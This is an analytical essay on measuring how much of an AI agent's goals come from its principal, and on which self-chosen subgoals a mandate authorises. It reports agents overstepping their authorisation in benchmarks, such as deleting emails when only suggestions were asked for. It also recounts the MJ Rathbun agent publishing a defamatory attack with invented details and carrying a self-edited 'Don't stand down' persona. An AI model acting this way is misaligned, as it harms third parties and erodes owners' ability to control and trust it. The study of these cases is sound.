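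Over a long run, the count tells the owner almost nothing. If "grow revenue" is one decision and the agent makes ten planning decisions a day, the agent's share is

after one day: 10/11 = 91%

after 30 days: 300/301 = 99.7%.

Weighting by dependence doesn't solve this. If all 300 later decisions depend on the mandate but not on one another, the mandate has a weight of 301 and the agent's share is 300/601, or just under half. With or without weighting, an agent that followed the most obvious plan would get the same share as one that turned the shop into a pottery school. To tell these agents apart, the owner would need to compare their decisions with what other agents would have done.

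Unattended work doesn't always give the agent a large share either, since the person may have set many of the objectives beforehand, as Holloran does. It is therefore important to know, for any such figure, what the person had decided before the agent started.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Another approach is to rate whole tasks by how much of the work AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three kinds of public measurement: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies allocate computing power. The R&D Automation Index is Anthropic's prototype for the first kind. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built it by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. It uses a scale from Epoch AI:

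| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
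| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that over 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher and that no measured area was fully autonomous. So at least 64 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level (level 3).

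When Claude "leads" research, a person still makes the high-level request. If the shop owner asked her agent to win back lapsed customers and it did everything else, the agent would be "leading" that task, although she had chosen its aim. As Mint describes the levels, a system identifies the problem and determines what work is needed only at level 5. Much of the rise to 26 per cent could therefore have happened without any change in who chose the research goals.

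Ratings of individual tasks would be more informative on this point than the total. Epoch AI tried to describe in more detail the tasks that require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training method. A rating of 4 on that task would be much better evidence about goals than a 4 on watching a training run for faults.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model that overrated Claude's contribution would make the 26 per cent too high. It should also have made the February figure too high, so this bias casts less doubt on the rise than on the 26 per cent itself. That holds only if the February and August records were comparable. If staff wrote more in August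 about what Claude had done on its own, the ratings could have risen even if the work had not changed.

The boundary between "close direction" and "supervises" is also vague, and most of the work was at level 3 or 4. A small change in how people worked with Claude, or in how the raters interpreted the scale, could have moved a lot of work across that boundary.

Another figure Anthropic published at the same time shows how much the agent's share depends on what counts as one decision. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent "decisions" from August. Its online monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, and only about 50 of the highest-priority transcripts a week reached a person for review. With so many decisions, each must be very small, perhaps a single action. If these were the unit, Anthropic's staff would have made practically none of the decisions in their own research, but if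 everything the monitor let through counted as accepted by Anthropic, the company would have made nearly all of them. Neither result would be a sensible measure of who sets the goals.

### Measures from outside the laboratories

Epoch AI proposed its scale in a public list of AI research tasks, three months before Anthropic used it. It modeled the list on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks they involve. O*NET's descriptions of research are too broad to track automation, so Epoch AI compiled more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5. It calls its ratings quite subjective. In the longer term, it aims to produce a list that people can use to track the share of tasks that are automated, design surveys and sort usage logs.

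A fixed list can miss changes in the work. Epoch AI points out that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog objects more broadly that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose the shop owner makes ten decisions a month about which products to sell. Her agent then starts testing product photographs, which nobody had done before, and makes 90 decisions a month about them. The agent now makes 90 per cent of the decisions, although the owner still makes all ten of hers.

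Asking staff is another option, though their answers are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size, its wording, and earlier research showing that people calibrate such answers poorly.

METR later ran its own investigation with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both figures estimate speed, and a laboratory could double its speed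 while people still chose every research goal. METR found that human researchers remained in control and that most of the acceleration came from AI assistance.

Outsiders can't fully check the investigation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That conclusion is closer to a weighted measure of the agent's share than any of the speed estimates, but it isn't quantified.

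*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several measures, because none tracks automation perfectly. Outsiders could start by using public sources to estimate the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power. Companies could track how researchers spend their time, what permissions their agents have and how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions. Some of this is commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals.

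Tracking the use of AI in high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring the agent's share of the goal content, since it in effect gives minor decisions no weight. But someone first has to identify the high-stakes decisions. A company would probably include the choice to train a new model but leave out an agent's choice of how much lost accuracy counts as "materially worse", even if months of later work depended on that threshold.

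## Measuring the agent's share by varying instruction and model

Counting decisions requires someone to judge who made each one, but two other measures don't. One compares the number of plans that an instruction rules out with the number it leaves to the agent. The other involves giving several instructions to several models and checking whether the plans change more with the instruction or with the model. The shop figures below only illustrate the arithmetic.

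### Counting the plans that remain

Suppose somebody lists every plan the shop could follow next quarter, and estimates how likely each one was before the owner typed anything. These probabilities form a reference distribution, q. If C is the set of plans the instruction allows, and the agent settles on plan p, then

instruction's information = −log₂ q(C)

agent's information = −log₂ q(p given C).

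Both are measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely plans. They add up to −log₂ q(p), the information in the whole plan.

With 1,024 equally likely plans, picking one takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. "Grow revenue" rules out half of them, such as plans to cut costs or close for the summer. Implied content rules out fraud, overspending and much else. The agent picks from what is left:

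| Source | Plans before | Plans after | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grow revenue" | 1,024 | 512 | 1 bit |
| Implied content | 512 | 64 | 3 bits |
| Agent | 64 | 1 | 6 bits |

The agent's share is 6/10, or 60 per cent. If the owner instead writes half a page about lapsed customers, free postage and a budget, leaving only 8 acceptable plans, the instruction supplies 7 bits and the agent supplies 3, so the agent's share is 30 per cent.

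If she wrote "grow revenue legally", some information would move from implied content to the instruction, because "legally" rules out plans that were already ruled out by implication. The agent would still choose from 64 plans, so it would still supply 6 bits. The environment can also have its own row. If the order history would lead any competent reader to drop 48 of the 64 plans, the history supplies 2 bits and the agent supplies the other 4.

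The measure also distinguishes between agents that make the same number of decisions. Suppose q assigns a probability of 1/2 to emailing lapsed customers, the most obvious of the allowed plans, and 1/1,024 to turning the shop into a pottery school. An agent that chooses the first plan supplies 1 bit, while one that chooses the second supplies 10 bits.

### A model that never varies

Nobody has a complete list of plans, so one option is to run the agent many times and measure how much its plans differ. The usual measure of spread is entropy, H, which Molinaro and colleagues used for the choice of potions. Here H is measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms.

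If the model chooses the Dutch plan every time, H is 0, even though the instruction doesn't determine the plan. Only someone who already knew the model could predict its choice. The instruction and implied content leave 64 plans, and the model eliminates 63 of them, so it supplies 6 bits on every run.

In general, the information the agent supplies on average is

H + D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's habits differ from the reference distribution over the allowed plans. A model that alternates at random between two of the 64 plans has an entropy of 1 bit and a divergence of 5, which again makes 6. Repeated runs of one model reveal only H. They therefore understate its share, and the understatement is worst for a model with strong habits. Someone who had tested only Claude Opus 4.1 in Szeider's experiment, for example, might have thought that the prompt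 called for philosophy.

### Human contribution to AI-assisted text

Researchers have built similar measures to estimate how much of an AI-assisted text comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, compared how surprising a text is to a language model with and without the prompt. For a prompt x and a text y, the human share is

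φ = 1 − I(y given x) / I(y),

where I is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text. If a text carries 100 units of surprise without the prompt and 40 with it, the human share is 60 per cent.

Xie and colleagues had models produce news articles, poems and abstracts of papers and patents from a full human text, a summary, a title or (except for poems) just a subject. The human share fell in that order. The measure agreed with human annotators about which of two texts had more human contribution in 95.93 per cent of 1,500 pairs. But the pairs all had scores more than 0.1 apart, and the instructions told annotators to judge contribution by the share of information, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Longer texts written from the same title had lower human shares, so a month of work from a two-word mandate would presumably have a very low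 human share.

The reference distribution here is the model's own, so strong habits again distort the measurement. Xie and colleagues found that the human share rose when they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They consider this correct, since a less random text depends more on its prompt. That is reasonable for measuring how tightly the prompt controls the text, but it would be misleading about how much of the goal content came from the human. If a model always answered "grow revenue" with the same plan, the plan would be fully predictable from the prompt, and the measure would credit all of it to the owner, who wrote only two words.

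Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to inflate the score. They gave a model the title of a news article and asked it to include eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. A model is very unlikely to produce such a code without the prompt but almost certain to produce it with one, so the person gets almost full credit for it. In a test on 30 news items, the articles with codes scored higher than articles written from a summary of the key ideas.

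In a larger test, Amin and colleagues added codes to 2,100 finished articles and scored each text twice, once with the codes in the recorded prompt and once without them. Including the codes raised the score every time, by an average of 32 to 51 points depending on the model. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked the codes into its articles itself, the same articles were scored 85 per cent human on average with the full prompt recorded and 15 per cent with the codes left out of it.

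They also proved a limit on any method that uses only the recorded prompt and the output. Suppose a person contributed an amount c if she wrote the prompt, and nothing if she pasted it from another model. The record is the same either way, so any estimate must be wrong by at least c/2 in one of the two cases. This problem arises routinely when agents delegate to other agents, because a subagent's log may not show which parts of its mandate came from the lead agent and which from the owner. Recording who wrote each line can fix this.

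Such measures are older than language models. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to calculate a person's causal responsibility when working with an automated system. A later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), describes the result as the average share of the person's unique contribution to the outcome. If everything the person knows about an event comes through the system, it's unclear how much of the outcome they are responsible for. ResQu assumes full knowledge of how the person and the machine behave, and that neither changes over time, but an agent that rewrites its own memory file changes within a day.

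### Dividing the variation

The variance measure doesn't need a list of plans. It needs a feature of the plan that someone can express as a number, such as the percentage of the budget that goes to advertising. The experimenter gives several instructions to several models, runs each combination several times, and treats each result as a sum:

result = overall average + instruction effect + model effect + interaction + run.

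The interaction is the part that appears only when a particular model gets a particular instruction. The run term covers differences between repeats of the same combination. Suppose these are the percentages for two models:

| Instruction | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grow revenue" | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| "Grow revenue this quarter" | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 25 | 65 | 45 |

Each model's average is 20 points from the overall average of 45, and each instruction's average is 5 points from it. The variance is therefore 20² = 400 for the model and 5² = 25 for the instruction, and the model explains

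400/425 = 94%.

There is no interaction, because the longer instruction adds 10 points for both models.

If repeated runs of each combination also had a standard deviation of 10 points, they would add 10² = 100 to the total. The model would then account for 76 per cent of the variation, the runs for 19 per cent and the instruction for 5 per cent. The variation between runs also counts toward the agent's share, unless something in the shop changed between them. An experimenter who tested only one model would see the variation between runs but miss the much larger difference between models.

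The 94 per cent is a result for these two instructions, and another choice can change it completely. Here the first instruction stays the same and the second one varies:

| Second instruction | Model A | Model B | Due to instruction | Due to model | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grow revenue this quarter" | 30 | 70 | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| "Grow revenue in a way you normally wouldn't" | 70 | 30 | 6% | 0% | 94% |
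| "Grow revenue without advertising" | 0 | 0 | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Each model reverses its usual choice when asked for something unusual, so neither the model nor the instruction alone explains much of the choice. The ban on advertising determines the choice for both models. The owner should therefore test instructions she might actually give, since she could get almost any answer by choosing strange ones.

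The closest published study is on a much smaller task. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and ran each combination 100 times. An automated system scored the originality of the ideas. This is how the variation divided, in per cent:

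| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Interaction | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Runs | 10.6 | 33.7 |

Several prompts pushed for originality, for example by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. None asked for a particular number of ideas, so the number depended mostly on the model. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 14 ideas on average, and GPT 5.1 gave more than 150. An open mandate should have a similar effect, with the owner influencing what she mentions and the model determining much of the rest.

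The percentages won't carry over to business plans. Even for plastic bottles, the four prompts that changed only the wording, format or spelling barely affected originality, so a study using just those would have found almost no effect of the prompt. Haase and colleagues also point out that "model" covers everything a provider bundles with it, including default settings and system prompts. An agent's scaffold would also count as part of the model unless the experimenter varied it separately.

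Studies of prompt sensitivity usually reword a prompt without changing what it means. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires this because its method treats any effect of the wording as measurement error. To measure the agent's share, an experimenter needs instructions with different meanings and several wordings of each. If "increase our revenue" also moved 10 points of the budget into advertising, it would be hard to attribute the 10 points in the first table to the owner.

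These studies also identify measurement mistakes that are easy to make. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper bound, because random differences between runs can inflate it. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) leaves the variation between runs undefined if a model gives fewer than two valid answers, so that a model that refuses to answer doesn't look perfectly consistent. The same rule should apply to agents that do nothing. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, warns that a change in the model during a study can look like random noise. An owner who spreads her test over a month may therefore compare two versions of the same model without realizing it.

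### Content that every model shares

Suppose six models all put about 45 per cent of the budget into advertising, whatever the instruction. There is almost no variation to divide between instruction and model, so the measure can't show where the 45 per cent came from. Any sensible shopkeeper might spend that much, or all six models may have learned from the same marketing blogs.

Plans written by people can help tell these apart. If twenty shopkeepers given the same instructions, order history and budget spend 10 per cent on average, the other 35 points are specific to the models as a group. If the shopkeepers also spend about 45 per cent, the figure is probably just common practice.

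The information measure has the same limitation if q comes from models. If half of the models start a newsletter, a model that starts one supplies only 1 bit. If q comes instead from shopkeepers, and one in 64 starts a newsletter, the same choice supplies 6 bits.

Molinaro and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their potion game. To allow for differences among people, they compared how far each model's run was from the most similar person with how far each person was from the most similar other person. None of the models fully matched the people's choices. The comparison could take longer with shopkeepers, who might need a day to write one plan, than with players choosing from six potions.

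### Removing parts of the prompt

It is also possible to keep the model and change what it reads. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, start from an action that an agent has already taken. They show the model the agent's history one piece at a time, and record how likely the action becomes after each piece. The score of piece i is the gain

gᵢ = log P(action given pieces 1 to i) − log P(action given pieces 1 to i − 1).

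They then examine the sentences in the highest-scoring pieces. For each sentence, they measure how much less likely the action is without it, and how likely the action is when the model is given only that sentence. Deletion alone can mislead when either of two sentences is enough to produce the action. If the mandate and the memory file both contain a request for recurring revenue, deleting only one of the requests doesn't change how likely the action is.

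In one of the eight hand-built cases, an agent instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 office chair. The highest-scoring message was the user's report that an expensive laptop, bought against the agent's advice, had paid off.

This method divides all the credit among pieces of text, so none goes to the model. At the shop, the plan to win over Dutch buyers would probably disappear if the owner deleted the Dutch orders from the history. It might also disappear if she kept the orders but used a different model. She needs both tests to discover that the plan depended on the orders and on how this model responded to them.

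The source also depends on what she wants explained. "Why the Netherlands?" leads to the order history, while "why another target?" leads to the scaffold's rule that there must always be an unmet target. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions about agents' actions. Their system identified the right source 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for the best of the leading models they tested. The system traces an action through the visible history and isn't meant to explain what happened inside the model.

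Finding the cause of a failure by reading a log seems to be harder. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that even the best method identifies the responsible step only about 14 per cent of the time on the Who&When benchmark. It proposes changing a step to see whether the outcome changes. The text that causes an action may also come well before it. In an example from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), an instruction stored in memory was the main cause of a disclosure that came several tool operations later. An owner who varies only the mandate would miss such a cause.

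### Choosing what to compare

A fair objection to the information measure is that q is arbitrary. If each of the 1,024 plans is split into four versions that differ only in the day the emails go out, there are 4,096 plans. "Grow revenue" still supplies 1 bit and implied content 3, but the agent now supplies 8, so its share rises from 60 to 67 per cent. Under the detailed instruction, its share rises from 30 to 42 per cent. A share therefore means little without the list of plans used to calculate it, although the agent has less to decide under the detailed instruction on either list.

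A different q can also change how two agents compare, as the newsletter example suggests. Real studies have this problem. For example, *Artificial Hivemind* used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and its result looked weaker when Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter one.

The choice of q is less arbitrary when someone has a specific question to answer. An owner deciding between two models needs a q based on what other models would have done, while one deciding between an agent and a human manager needs a q based on managers' plans. Either owner can also repeat the calculation with a second q and distrust any conclusion that changes.

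The objection that bits ignore importance is harder to answer. An agent supplies 6 bits when it picks one of 64 equally likely photographs of a teapot, but only 1 bit when it chooses, with even odds, between keeping the shop open and closing it. Amin and colleagues' random codes relied on the same weakness. Mathematicians have a similar problem when they credit AI for part of a proof. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) points out that a short lemma may deserve prominent mention if it removes the main obstacle to a theorem.

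The owner could count two plans as the same unless she cares about the difference. The 64 photographs would then count as one plan and add nothing, while closing the shop would still count. But she would have to judge which differences matter, just as she would when weighting decisions. The variance measure also requires this judgement, because she has to choose which feature to measure. The 94 per cent applies only to advertising, and she may care much more about whether the agent lies to customers.

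Neither measure needs someone to judge who decided what, but both need someone to choose which features of the plans matter. The owner can at least choose them before she sees any plans, for example by writing down "advertising, discounts and honesty with customers", so that she can't later pick whichever feature makes the agent look most obedient.

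## Which invented subgoals a mandate authorises

An agent that supplies most of the goal content hasn't necessarily overstepped. The shop owner who types "grow revenue" wants the agent to choose subgoals, and she would be disappointed if it chose none. But she hasn't agreed in advance to everything that would raise revenue. Whether a subgoal serves the mandate and whether the principal has permitted it are separate questions, and the answers can differ:

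| | The owner has permitted it | The owner hasn't permitted it |
|---|---|---|
| It serves the mandate | Email lapsed customers | Borrow 5,000 euros in the shop's name to pay for advertising |
| It doesn't serve the mandate | Answer every message within a day, even from people who will never buy | Spend three days arguing with a critic |

By taking the loan, the agent commits the owner to a debt she never agreed to, even if the advertising brings in 9,000 euros of orders and revenue grows. The rule about messages comes from her standing instructions, so the agent should follow it even when spending the time on other work would earn more.

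An agent can exceed its mandate without causing harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some itself. They are promotions and unimportant threads, so she loses nothing. But she had only asked for suggestions, and she now has reason to wonder what else the agent will do without asking.

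### Authority in agency law

Courts have long had to decide what human agents may do under vague instructions. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of US law, calls an agent's real permission "actual authority". Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the action. Section 2.02 extends this to actions that the principal's words or conduct imply, and to actions necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Lawyers usually call this unstated part implied authority.

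If a business owner tells her agent to sell mugs to cafés, it has implied authority to write a price list and pay the postage on a few samples, because selling the mugs would be hard without them. It doesn't have implied authority to borrow money, because few people who ask for sales expect to go into debt.

Whether a belief is reasonable depends first on what the agent knows the principal means. Where it doesn't know, it depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand her. An agent that had read her message turning down the voucher site would therefore have had no authority to hold the 30 per cent sale. Authority can also lapse. The owner may have allowed 300 euros for advertising, but if a letter then shows she can't pay the rent, the agent should check before it spends the money.

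The analogy with software has limits. A legal agent is a person, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court might therefore give little weight to the owner's argument that her program exceeded its authority. Unlike a human agent, the shop agent also has no job to lose and no money to pay compensation with if it oversteps.

The test of reasonable belief carries over surprisingly well, because the owner can ask what a sensible person with the same files and messages would have concluded, without finding out what the model believes. The law also helps correct the habit in computing of treating access as permission. The shop agent may have the password to the bank account, but that shows only what it can do. Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that being able to delete files doesn't give an agent permission to delete them.

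### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires the model and the user to share a clear "scope of autonomy". This scope defines which subgoals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or using data), and when the model must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants to plan and book a business trip to London. The model first lists the flights, hotel and transfers it has in mind, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. The model has still chosen most of the details, but the user sees them before any money is spent.

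The model must then stay within the scope, even if an action outside it seems to be in the user's interest, but it can ask for a wider scope. Every scope needs a time limit. Deception, acquiring resources, creating sub-agents and self-modification always require explicit authorisation. Within the scope, the model should prefer actions it can undo, so it might archive old emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also warns against asking about trivial steps, because users may get into the habit of approving everything.

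A separate rule, "No other objectives", allows the model to pursue only goals "entailed by applicable instructions". Its examples include self-preservation and selling OpenAI's products, so it can be read as forbidding added aims and leaving means and specifications to the agreed scope. This is more workable than a literal reading, which would leave the shop agent with almost nothing to do. "Grow revenue" doesn't entail emailing lapsed customers or approaching cafés, because the agent could grow revenue without doing either. A literal reading would also conflict with *Our approach to the Model Spec*, in which OpenAI expects agents to fill in details when instructions are underspecified. A two-word mandate doesn't come with a scope, so the agent or the owner has to propose one. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

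A scope for the shop could be short:

- Choose which products to promote, write to customers and edit the product pages.
- Spend up to 300 euros on advertising.
- Ask before offering a discount, signing anything or criticising anyone in public.
- Stop on 30 June and report.

The agent can still decide between lapsed customers and cafés, but it can't take out the loan.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Under it, Claude should consider the immediate request, the goal behind it and the unstated standards that a good answer should meet, and interpret people neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, if a programmer asks it to fix one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Claude should also stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. An agent that works this way can start without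 negotiating its scope, but its owner then depends on it to infer what she would allow.

### Whether agents ask

These rules help only if agents follow them. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and used them to develop 286 test tasks. For each task, they recorded the instruction, what would count as completing it and which actions would exceed it. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account. The agents could complete every task without overstepping. They could also ask a simulated user for permission, but no access controls stopped them from acting without it.

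Four models in three scaffolds overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. They overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9 per cent) as when it wouldn't (20.8 per cent). More reasoning made no overall difference. Ordinary pressures from the user's wording or the surroundings led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in the environment (23.5 per cent against 17.6 per cent), possibly because developers have worked harder on resisting attacks. All the tasks derive from known failures, so these rates don't estimate how often models overstep in everyday work.

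Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. Asking probably helps, because the simulated user refused any proposal outside the assignment. But agents may have asked more often in tasks where the assignment's limits were easier to see, which would explain some of the difference.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares what models judge to be right with what they do. In each of its 156 scenarios, the model is given a proposed action and can take it, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one respect. In one pair, the proposed action is moving a meeting, and the user has asked the agent either to move it or only to look for conflicts. When the user hadn't requested the action, all ten models became less willing to take it, by 78 to 100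 percentage points. Three human annotators' votes for acting fell less, from 80.6 to 52.8 per cent.

Every model asked the user less often when it had tools and had to choose its own action than when it judged a proposed one. One model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. These drops may be partly harmless, because a model that picks its own action can pick one that needs no permission. In a separate test, three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, so an owner is likely to get better results by writing down when the agent must ask than by trusting it to notice.

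Agents also ask needless questions, but this is apparently a smaller problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts user-reported failures, counts 276 cases of agents taking consequential steps without asking and 81 of agents asking unnecessarily. But users may be less likely to report a question that took only a few seconds to answer.

Programming has better methods for choosing which questions to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. An older method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs from the same request and ask about the points where they behave differently. This produces many unnecessary questions, presumably because programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about. *CONTRA* filters out such questions, and it beat the older methods with all four agents tested. A shop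 agent could similarly draft several plans and ask the owner only about differences that matter to her, such as whether to offer discounts.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and his later posts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month.

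The operator described the agent's scope as finding bugs in scientific open-source software, fixing them and submitting the fixes. The operator also told it to blog frequently about its work and to set itself reminders to check for mentions on GitHub, where it submitted its code. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", according to the statement Shambaugh reproduces.

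The agent found a matplotlib issue, labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), that suggested a small performance improvement. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code, so Shambaugh closed the agent's submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The agent had searched his past contributions and personal information, and it presented invented details as facts. It later apologised and continued submitting code to other projects.

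The agent's behaviour had several likely sources:

| What the agent did | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a fix to matplotlib | Mandate for the type of work, model for the choice of project | The operator left it to find projects |
| Answered comments without asking | Standing instructions | The reminders and "you respond, dont ask me" |
| Published its side of the story | Standing instructions | The order to blog and to document its activity on GitHub |
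| Treated the rejection as something to fight | Persona file, by the operator or through self-edits | "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary" |
| Researched the maintainer | Model, perhaps encouraged by the persona file | The file told it to be resourceful and search for answers |
| Attacked his character and invented details | Model | No known instruction asked for either |
| Apologised | Model or operator | The operator told it to "act more professional" after the attack |
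| Continued submitting code | Mandate | The operator had not withdrawn it |

These attributions are guesses, because nobody appears to have rerun the agent without the blog or the line about not standing down. The operator also switched between several companies' models, so "model" in the table could mean any of them.

The persona file is the hardest source to trace. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and invited it to rewrite the file as it learned who it was. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others look like a model's writing. The operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up ideas there. A persona file normally counts as part of the standing instructions, but any lines the agent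 wrote itself count as the agent's contribution.

Shambaugh considered three explanations for the attack and estimated the odds of each:

- The agent acted autonomously (75 per cent). It was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours into that stretch. It produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have done by hand. Their style differed from the operator's, right down to the type of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a trolling motive.
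- The operator directed or approved the attack (20 per cent). The operator is anonymous, and nobody can verify the statement or the persona file. The operator could have sent the agent a message at any time, and waited six days before coming forward. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent soon after the story spread, although Shambaugh suspects an unrelated opportunist.
- A human posed as an agent (5 per cent). No attack of this kind had happened before, and a study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook.

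The 59 hours of activity are good evidence against a human working alone. They help less in choosing between the first two explanations, because a one-line order to retaliate would have left the same trace on GitHub. The operator denies giving such an order. The operator's statement does contain the words "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing. If the operator did order the attack, the attack was an assigned task and the agent invented only its details.

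If the agent acted alone, it may have meant the attack to serve its mandate. Shambaugh saw the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it a means of fulfilling the mandate, although a bad one. The post also presented the dispute as a fight over whether AI should be allowed to contribute at all, which looks more like an added aim.

The operator had permitted much of what led up to the attack, including publishing blog posts without review. The persona file listed two prohibitions and described everything else as "fair game". But one prohibition was "Don't be an asshole", and speculating about a volunteer's insecurities clearly broke it, so the agent had no authority from the operator to publish the attack. The operator also could not give permission on matplotlib's behalf. The original submission followed the mandate exactly, but it still broke the project's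 policy.

### Who answers for a subgoal nobody assigned

Agents can't pay damages or serve a sentence, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) quote a computer science professor who compares AI to a dog whose owner gets sued if it bites someone.

The argument for holding the principal responsible is that a broad mandate spares the principal the work of specifying every subgoal, and in return the principal should answer for the choices it could foreseeably lead to. By this reasoning, MJ Rathbun's operator didn't need to foresee an attack on Shambaugh in particular to be responsible, because an agent told to publish without review and push back against criticism is likely to publish something unfair about somebody eventually. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable, make agents traceable to their operators, and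 require platforms to enforce this.

The operator could reasonably be defended for the first post, because the persona file was fairly tame and no similar attack was known. Shambaugh himself remarks on how ordinary the file was. That defence is poor for leaving the agent running for six more days, since by then the operator knew what the agent could do. The only correction mentioned in the statement was "you should act more professional".

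Developers may share the responsibility, because they chose some of the conditions in which the agent formed its subgoals. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, OpenClaw's default persona file contains the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". The file also invites agents to edit it. A developer whose software runs on thousands of computers can see the effects of such a default more easily than any single operator can. The company behind the model could also have trained it not to write personal attacks on private individuals. That company had less chance of noticing a pattern in the agent's activity, because the operator had deliberately spread it across several companies.

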